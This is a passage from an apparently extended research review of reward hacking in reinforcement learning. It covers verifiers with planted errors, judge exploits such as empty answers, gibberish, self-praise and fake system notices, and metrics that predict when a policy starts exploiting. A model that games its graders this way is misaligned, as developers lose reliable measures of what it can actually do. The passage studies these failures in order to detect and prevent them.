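Average true reward is a sum over many behaviours, so it can peak even if each behaviour's contribution keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose that growing skill adds 3(1 − e^(−d/5)) to true reward, with diminishing returns, while an exploit subtracts 0.1d, a loss that grows at a constant rate from the first step. True reward then peaks at 1.6 near d = 9 and returns to zero near d = 30. At the peak, the exploit has already subtracted 0.9, more than a third of the 2.5 that skill has added. True reward peaks when the loss starts growing faster than the gain, which in this example is long after exploitation begins.

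Gao and colleagues' own account of their curves has some of the shortfall starting at once. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every increase in the proxy score is noise from the beginning. This effect alone would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy's responses becoming unlike those the proxy was trained on.

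Their curves therefore support the rise-and-fall claim but not the two stronger claims, because we can't tell from average scores how common false positives were or whether skill had stopped improving.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did count the false positives in a robotics experiment, reported in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of each attempt. Robometer often gives a high score to an attempt that opens the wrong drawer. The simulator recorded which drawer had opened, so they could sort the attempts without relying on Robometer. The table gives percentages of attempts, averaged over five training runs. The last column is a rough hack share because it assumes that the accepted attempts were exactly the successes and the wrong-drawer attempts.

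| Training iteration | Success | Wrong drawer | Wrong drawer as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 16.6 | 42 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 17.3 | 42 |
| 20 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 42 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 19.3 | 40 |
| 40 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 39 |

Skill and exploitation grew together, and exploitation's share barely changed. That share was already too high at the first checkpoint to fit the low-share claim. Someone watching only the success rate would have seen steady progress, with no drop to prompt them to intervene.

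The changes at the early checkpoints are small compared with the uncertainty, and this policy already had some training on learned rewards, including Robometer's. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a policy that had not been trained on learned rewards. Over 40 iterations, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer attempts by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

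Luo and colleagues explain the joint growth with a rule for the start of training under a strong KL penalty:

growth rate of an outcome = its average score − the average score of all attempts

For the policy with no earlier reward training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts were both far above average, and both began to become more frequent immediately. This growth is relative to each outcome's current frequency, so a very rare false positive could still become common late in training.

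The comparison changes when one outcome can only replace another. In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes, and it chose between them by position. Luo and colleagues predicted from the starting policy's scores that training would favour the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

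True reward can also fall while exploitation grows. In a restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot's movements. In both runs with GRPO, it settled on the patterns with the highest scores, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. Out of 64 test attempts, wrong-drawer openings rose by 46 in one run and 39 in the other, while successes fell by 8 and 6.

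### Runs with no initial rise

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling against it never lowers true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns in true reward under best-of-n sampling: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

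If optimization multiplies each response's probability by exp(s × proxy score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, then as s increases from 0, average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true reward among the starting policy's responses. True reward therefore rises at first if better responses tend to get higher proxy scores, even if the proxy also rewards an exploit.

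Extreme errors in the proxy score can prevent the initial rise in true reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true reward than it had.

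When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy score while staying close to the starting policy by producing extreme responses very rarely. Suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t², a heavy-tailed distribution. A new policy could produce such errors with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before, which adds at least about 10 to the average proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.001 for t = 100,000. If the original probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was. In the heavy-tailed examples, at least 99% of the responses are neither better nor worse than before, so the proxy score rises sharply without any gain in skill.

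If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy's true reward grow indefinitely. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true reward.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best one in 1% of responses would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The researchers point out that the harmful policies are only one family among many with high scores, and that training may not lead to them. Reinforcement learning would also rarely or never sample a one-in-a-million response, so it would have little or no chance to reinforce it.

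A pass/fail verifier cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because no response scores above 1. If it also accepts every correct response, the covariance is c(1 − p), where c is the probability of a correct response and p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. This is positive for any prompt that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so under the idealized update true reward always rises at first. The probability of a false positive, f, starts rising at the same time, at the rate f(1 − p).

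## An arithmetic verifier with planted errors

An idealized update changes the probability of each response separately. An update to a real language model affects many responses at once, so rewarding a false positive can also raise or lower the probability of correct answers. Egashira and colleagues observed both effects when they planted errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers.

### The task and the errors

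A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the longest have six terms. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two open models from different families. Egashira and colleagues trained each for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 problems per step. No problem appeared twice, so scoring each step's 256 responses with a perfect verifier gave the true reward on unseen problems.

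Both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. Even before training, the Qwen model solved 86% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Lowering its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes it choose likely tokens more often, raised its untrained score from 20.6% to 53.3%. Training therefore mostly had to make correct answers more frequent. This gives learning the task a head start over exploiting the verifier, but that head start would be missing on problems the model almost never solves.

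In most runs, the verifier had one kind of planted error. With random errors, it accepted a fixed fraction of wrong answers or rejected a fixed fraction of correct ones. With format errors, it rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula or, in a second version, correct answers that lacked it. With near-miss errors, it accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the true value. With keyword errors, it accepted any response containing "Certainly" or, in other runs, "python".

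Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes by the shape of the true-reward curve. In a delay, true reward lags behind that of a run with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to near zero.

The table gives results on 500 new problems with 16 responses to each. "Average" is the percentage of responses that were correct, and "any of 16" is the percentage of problems with at least one correct response.

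| Verifier | Qwen, average | Qwen, any of 16 | OLMo, average | OLMo, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (temperature 1) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
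| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 68.2 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

### Errors that mostly delay learning

Qwen scored only 3.4 percentage points lower when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random. At the start, this verifier rewarded about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the hack share, the fraction of rewarded answers that were wrong, was about two thirds. By the end it had fallen to about 10% because Qwen was giving few wrong answers.

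Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this tolerance with a single quantity:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Here the false-positive rate is a fraction of wrong responses, and the false-negative rate a fraction of correct ones. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. With w for the probability of a wrong response and η for the learning rate, their simplest model gives

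rate of change of w = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

As long as J is positive, wrong responses become rarer. If 20% of responses are correct and the verifier accepts half of the wrong ones, J/σ is about 1.0, compared with 2.5 for a perfect verifier, so learning starts in the same direction but at about 40% of its normal speed.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems, with five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Their model started at 12.8% correct and reached 20.8% with no planted errors. At J = 0.3 it reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. At J = 0 it barely improved, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. The sign of J therefore predicted the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the slower runs would eventually have caught up, but their analysis implies that these runs would not under a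 KL penalty, which holds the policy at a balance point that depends on J.

OLMo's result when half of its correct answers were rejected raises the same doubt. It finished 13.5 points below the run with a perfect verifier, which is a large gap if the rejections only delayed learning, and Gupta and Joshi classify the result as a lower endpoint. They also cite Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed under random flips at J = 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

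Systematic false negatives also delayed improvement at the task, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected the formula marker, the policy first dropped the marker and then improved at arithmetic. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, which initially included almost all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. In both cases the policy had to learn to avoid rejection before it could improve at the task, although the reward it gained this way was for correct answers.

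### Near misses and the loss of signal

When the verifier accepted near misses, true reward rose well above its starting level and then stalled. The false-positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50, a tenth of the way through training, and almost every response passed from then on. If each response passes 99% of the time, all four responses in a group pass 96% of the time, and those groups contribute nothing to the update.

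Skill and exploitation are hard to separate in the first 50 steps. A policy that adds more carefully gets more answers exactly right and also brings more of its wrong answers into the accepted range. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, can rise while false positives become less common, because there are fewer wrong answers. About 79% of Qwen's responses were wrong at the start and about a third at the end. If the verifier initially accepted more than roughly 42% of wrong answers, the policy produced fewer false positives at the end than at the start, even if the verifier was by then accepting every wrong answer.

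The low-share claim fails here whatever the initial rate. Because the verifier accepted nearly every response, the hack share equals the fraction of responses that were wrong, which was about a third for Qwen and nearly half for OLMo. The saturation claim also fails, because the runs with a perfect verifier show that Qwen had at least 16 more points to gain and OLMo at least 39. Skill stopped improving because the verifier had stopped distinguishing right responses from wrong ones.

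The stall even somewhat reduced what OLMo could already do. Its average score more than tripled, but the percentage of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 75.8% to about 70%.

### Two keywords, two kinds of harm

With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy learned to open its response with the word and still work through the sum, usually correctly. True reward rose as the trigger became more frequent, but learning stalled once the word was enough to pass. Qwen's true reward ended at 64.3%, though it still solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, almost as many as after training with a perfect verifier. The policy had kept most of its ability, but training no longer rewarded it for solving problems reliably.

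With "python", the policy wrote Python code for the sum, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word. For the example above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave −33.054. Any early improvement had disappeared by the end of training. Qwen's average score had fallen to 0.6%, and the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts had fallen from 86.2% before training to 4.0%.

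These outcomes call for different remedies. A policy that has lost its learning signal can resume learning with a better verifier, and stopping the run early would gain little. A policy that is losing skill gets worse with every step, so stopping at the right time could preserve much of its skill.

Arunkumar and colleagues found both kinds of harm in their access-control task. An exact verifier raised the model's true score from 0.731 to 0.871. A verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons cited for it, gave nearly every response full marks, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update and the true score drifted to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. With a verifier that did not penalize irrelevant reasons, updates continued, and the policy learned to pad its answers with such reasons. A typical response late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision.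 The padding was visible within the first third of training, before the policy had learned the task.

The pattern in the arithmetic runs held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. With one of the other algorithms, however, true reward under near-miss errors plateaued until about step 200, then declined slightly as the policy began producing more answers that were close but wrong.

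### Conditional advantage

To explain why the two keywords had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × the sum of A*(y) over all responses y in S_t

S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage that response y would receive from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same prompt. For example, in a group of four responses with one correct, the correct response has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage in that group is +0.58 if it appears in the correct response and one wrong response, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong responses.

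They then trained OLMo in about 60 runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They had measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage in 10,240 responses from the untrained model. The four phrases below illustrate combinations of the two.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in each addition step |
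| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and never answers |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in otherwise normal working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Drops the phrase and solves the problem |

A frequent trigger with positive conditional advantage spreads quickly, and some correct working spreads with it, so true reward rises until nearly every response passes. When a frequent trigger has negative conditional advantage, the behaviour that spreads interferes with solving the problem, and true reward collapses.

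Whether a rare trigger spreads depends more on what correct answers look like. A rare trigger with positive conditional advantage spreads because training also reinforces the correct responses that contain it. In this case, learning the task helps spread the exploit, and the result is again a plateau.

A rare trigger with negative conditional advantage dies out, even though every response that contains it earns full reward. A phrase that appears in 5.9% of responses appears in only about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for a phrase that appears in 12.8%. In groups without the trigger, updates favour features that correct responses share, and this trigger is more typical of wrong ones. The advantage of a passing response also shrinks as more of its group passes, so responses with the trigger gain almost no advantage by the time the policy solves most problems.

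This is the one combination in which the policy learned the task and never took up the exploit. "Rare" is relative here, since even "add the first" appeared in one response in twenty. If a trigger appeared once in ten thousand responses, the policy might never take it up during the run, whatever its conditional advantage, or might do so much later.

Conditional advantage also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never produced the word "python", so rewarding that word had no effect on it. When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the model levelled off much lower than the base models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already give many correct answers without the word, so rewarding the word did little to promote correct working. Near-miss errors made this model collapse at all but the smallest tolerance. Egashira and colleagues attribute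 the collapse to the model already being nearly right most of the time, though that would not explain why it got worse instead of just failing to improve.

Learning the task can also lead a policy to an exploit. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a set interval, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training. Policies most often exploited intervals around a length of 300, which is about the length their responses settle at when they train with a perfect verifier.

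### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and true reward was close to that of a run with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage uses true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works.

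Competition between answering correctly and using the trigger fits the result better. If a wrong answer with the trigger passes 50% of the time, ordinary responses pass more often once more than half of them are correct. If it passes 80% of the time, more than 80% of ordinary responses have to be correct, and by then the trigger may already have spread. If it always passes, ordinary responses can match its pass rate but never exceed it.

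With a trigger that worked 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward initially fell as it had with the fully reliable trigger, but it began to recover after about step 100 and reached a moderate level. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that it recovered because the verifier still rejects a fifth of wrong answers, and no correct ones, once every response contains the trigger. J is then 0.2, so the policy can slowly learn to answer correctly. In this run the policy exploited the verifier before it learned the task, and stopping when true reward first fell would have missed the recovery.

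### Fewer errors, more harm

In the near-miss experiments so far, the verifier accepted answers on both sides of the true value. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on one side only. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed and lowered the initial false-positive rate, but true reward ended lower, especially for OLMo.

They infer that the one-sided range pushed the policy towards overestimating or underestimating. For a true answer of 79.637 and a tolerance of 10%, the two-sided verifier accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. It doesn't reward further precision within that range, but a policy that makes small mistakes still does best by aiming at the true value, which is in the middle. If only overestimates pass, the range starts at 79.637 and an answer slightly too low fails, so a policy that is not perfectly accurate earns more by aiming at about 83.6 than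 at the true value.

Initial accuracy was also a poor guide to how much damage a verifier did in Arunkumar and colleagues' study. The decision-only verifier preferred the worse of two responses 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the verifier that ignored padding did so 20.8% of the time. The verifier that ignored padding still did more damage, because the decision-only verifier had almost stopped producing updates. They therefore weight a verifier's errors by how much updating takes place. However, the size of the damage did not replicate across their other setups.

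### Alternating with a perfect verifier

Occasional access to a perfect verifier can prevent some of this harm. Egashira and colleagues substituted one at every tenth step, or 50 of the 500 steps, in runs that would otherwise have levelled off, and true reward then followed something closer to a delayed curve. Once nearly every response passes the flawed verifier, the steps that use it have little effect on the policy, so the few steps with the perfect verifier can determine what the policy learns.

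The "python" runs needed a perfect verifier much more often. Using it every tenth step only slightly slowed their collapse, but using it every second step prevented it. The nine flawed steps between accurate ones damage the policy here, which makes the next accurate step less useful. If only 2% of responses are correct, about 92% of groups of four contain no correct response, and the policy learns nothing from those groups even with a perfect verifier. Accurate checks therefore help more before a collapse than after it.

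In most of the rescued runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, so the false-positive rate on the flawed verifier's steps still rose to 1. The policy's true reward recovered, but the flawed verifier would still have accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave.

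## Language-model judges and when their loopholes are found

In the arithmetic experiments, the starting model already used some of the trigger phrases in more than a tenth of its responses. Language-model judges have errors that nobody planted, and they wrongly accept some responses that a policy would hardly ever give while trying to solve a problem, such as a single punctuation mark. The clearest cases of late exploitation involve such responses.

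### A judge that failed after 450 iterations

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and several verifiers. In one run, a rule-based checker compared each final answer with the answer key. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, either as released or fine-tuned to judge answers, re-graded every answer the checker rejected. To measure true reward, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and graded them with GPT-4o, whose grades agreed closely with those of human annotators.

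Fine-tuning improved the judge on a fixed test set. Among answers the rules rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. In training, its reward tracked GPT-4o's until about iteration 450 and then rose sharply. GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run, and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy had mostly learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. No similar divergence occurred in training with the rule-based checker or with the judge without fine-tuning.

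Before the collapse, average benchmark accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the run that used the judge without fine-tuning. The policy had therefore made about 90% of the gain seen in that run, where the judge was not exploited. This fits the rise-and-fall claim and probably the low-share claim, although an average reward that matches true accuracy does not prove that false positives were rare. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of all responses and wrongly rejects another 5% gives the same average reward as a perfect judge. The remaining gap of 1.7 points is too small to show whether skill had stopped improving.

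The original judge was not obviously safer than the fine-tuned version, even though the policies exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues gave both judges nonsense answers to 471 problems. The original accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rates were 29.5% and 10.6%, yet gibberish became one of the two main exploits. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original judge. A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out reasoning accepted almost none of the nonsense, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout.

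### How much onset varies between seeds

These results come from individual runs, whereas Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran each experiment with ten seeds. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, sampling 16 responses per step, with a 30-billion-parameter judge that answered only "Yes" or "No". They call a run collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 responses are false positives. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, a set of competition problems, and three of ten on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

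Of the ten GSM8K runs, seven had between 25 and 144 false positives, two had 236 and 275, and one had 5,629. In the run with 5,629, 93% of accepted responses were wrong. In the other two collapsed runs, about 19% were wrong, no higher than in the run with 144 false positives, so only one of the three was a takeover. At 16 responses per step, 5,629 false positives take at least 352 steps, so exploitation in that run began before step 150. The nine other runs, with the same settings, went to step 500 without a takeover.

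Li and colleagues describe one collapsed MATH run in which the policy wrote coherent solutions until about step 149, then gave shorter responses, and was returning empty strings by step 170. Gupta and Joshi give 170 steps as the approximate time for collapsed MATH runs in general, but the figure comes from this one seed. Across both datasets, 88% of false positives were empty responses. A few runs heavily influence that percentage too, since the worst GSM8K run alone produced 43% of all false positives.

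Exploitation may not fully explain the shift to empty answers. The MATH run described above produced only 216 false positives, 200 of them empty or nearly so. If almost all of its roughly 5,300 later responses were empty, the judge accepted only about 4% of them. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a hardened judge to reject such responses, and two of the ten MATH runs with that judge still ended with very short outputs but few false positives. Unstable training could have pushed the policy towards empty answers, and when every response in a group fails, the policy receives no update to correct this.

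Whether training collapsed depended more on the judge than on the seed. Omni-Judge is a model built for grading mathematics. For 58% of wrong answers, at least one of several hundred short strings made it accept the answer when added to the end. The most effective strings imitated chat formatting, but the policy never produced them, and training against Omni-Judge caused no collapse. With another judge, General-Verifier, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all responses were false positives. When a solution was cut off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier generated one itself. A truncated solution requires no unusual string, so the policy probably found this error quickly.

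### Planting one bias at a time

Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL to compare the onsets of different exploits under controlled conditions. It uses two judges. One scores each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other only checks for a planted feature. The policy trains on a combination of the two:

training reward = clean score + α × b

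b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The clean score serves as the true reward. In a small check, it was within 0.095 of human scores on average, but the model that produces it may have its own biases.

The onset is the first step t that meets two conditions:

G(t) ≥ g and M(t) ≥ m

G is the average difference between training reward and clean score, and M is the percentage of high-scoring responses that have the planted feature. Both are averages over five steps. Wang and colleagues used three values of g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four of m (15, 20, 25 and 30). Each of the twelve combinations gives a step, and they took the most common one as the onset. When α is 0.5, G is half the share of responses that earn the bonus, so the values of g correspond to shares of 16%, 20% and 24%.

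Four biases were planted in each of two tasks, instruction following and medical questions. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, the tone bias rewarded blessings and similar pleasantries, the self-praise bias rewarded responses that praised themselves, and the format bias rewarded a fixed structure. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained once in each setting.

| Task | Bias | Onset step | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
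|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Tone | none | | |
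| Medical questions | Format | none | | |

The odds ratio for the first 60 steps is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.20/0.80) / (0.32/0.68), or about 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses, so training on the clean score alone would tend to increase its frequency. Conditional advantage measured the same relationship in the arithmetic experiments.

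Within each task, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. This pattern depends heavily on self-praise, which has by far the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. The other four ratios are all close to 1, yet their onsets range from step 68 to step 301. Wang and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the relationship held at every bonus size. With α at 0.3, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on medical questions (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The mismatch was similar with α at 1.0. If the ratio covers only the first 30 steps, it puts these two biases in the wrong order for all three bonuses.

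The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the feature appears. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited biases were too rare in their tasks, since answers to formatting instructions seldom end with a blessing. A larger bonus sometimes led to earlier exploitation. On medical questions, the lexical feature reached 20% of responses at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. The format feature reached 20% at about step 170 whatever the bonus. Even when told to produce the required structure, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so this exploit required some skill at producing the structure.

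It is less clear how much of the task the policy had learned by the onset of each exploit. Wang and colleagues describe the clean score as levelling off or falling after onset in the lexical and self-praise runs, but this does not establish whether it was still rising at onset in each of the six runs.

By the end of training, late exploitation had done at least as much harm as early exploitation. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4. The models trained with lexical and tone biases, which they exploited before step 100, finished at 44.4 and 43.2. The model that began exploiting a self-praise bias at step 460 finished at 36.1, well below its starting score. It also had the lowest final score on an instruction-following benchmark.

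### Errors that ordinary answers already trigger

A judge can also misgrade ordinary responses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured the exploitation rate, the share by weight of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

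The rise from 39% to 65% described earlier occurred with the weak judge on medical questions. On science questions, the rate with the same judge rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise as the smaller policy when trained against the weak judge on medical questions. These estimates are conservative because they require the whole panel to reject a criterion.

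Because the rate is a share of new credits, it can rise without any increase in exploitation. Suppose an early interval has 61 genuine new credits and 39 false ones. If a later interval also has 39 false credits but only 21 genuine ones, the rate climbs from 39% to 65% because the policy is running out of real improvements. Mahmoud and colleagues report that later training produced more false credits of the same kinds, so the drop in genuine credits is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

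In either case, the rates in the first interval were high enough to rule out the low-share claim. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The weak judge gave false credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or covered the right topic without making the right point. Imperfect answers often do these things, so the false credits did not depend on unusual strings of text. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, compared with about 5% for the strong judge. The same kinds of error appeared in roughly the same proportions throughout training and under both judges.

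The policy became worse in some respects even though the strong judge's exploitation rate stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report that when strong models compared whole responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made responses more complete by the rubric's standards but also longer and less accurate. The exploitation rate does not capture this because the panel uses the same rubric as the judge.

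### Predicting the first exploit

If a policy has to produce a false positive before training can reinforce it, a developer should be able to estimate which one it will exploit first. Lyu and colleagues calculate what they call the exposure of each candidate string before training:

exposure = responses per step × rate at which the starting policy produces the string × rate at which the judge accepts it

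The result is the expected number of false positives from that string in each training step. They studied 14 families of nonsense answers, including the opening brace and gibberish that had fooled Huang and colleagues' judge. They measured acceptance by submitting a string from each family as the answer to 471 problems, and production by drawing 4,000 responses from the starting policy.

Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced such answers by itself (19 of 174,760 responses). They therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages among the strings from seed to seed. This let them vary a string's frequency without changing the judge.

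The main experiments were 36 runs of 300 steps each, across seven judges. The policy exploited a string in 12 of them, and in all 12 the first string to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The string that the judge accepted most often was the first to spread in only 6 of the 12, and the string that the policy produced most often was the first in only 2.

In six later runs they seeded just two strings, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler rules gave different predictions. They recorded each prediction before training, and the one based on exposure was correct every time. The table shows one run of each pair, with 256 responses per step.

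| Judge | String | Produced by policy (%) | Accepted by judge (%) | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast that the answer is correct | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Step 60 |
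| | Fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | None |

Exposure also predicted timing. In the main runs, the first onsets followed

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. An exposure of 3.33 gives a predicted onset at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and the observed onset was step 60. All six two-string runs fell inside their windows, though the windows are wide and every onset came earlier than the central prediction.

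The method's predictions were sometimes wrong. No string with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the main runs, but one run against General-Verifier had an exposure of 2.74 and no exploitation. In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one string and predicted which string would replace it. They were right in three of them. In the fourth, they predicted the fake system notice, but a string ranked third by exposure became common instead. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and the policy's responses overall 26% of the time, so producing the notice brought almost no advantage.

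Exposure also does not indicate what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second string later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses contain an exploit that usually passes, only a more reliable one can score above the average. The string that a policy finds first may therefore not be the one it ends up using over a long run.

Lyu and colleagues' results help explain why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge failed while the less accurate original did not. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, and the original on only 13%. Averaging over all empty symbols had hidden most of this difference. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against each judge on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original in one.

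### Is the skill easier, or the loophole rarer?

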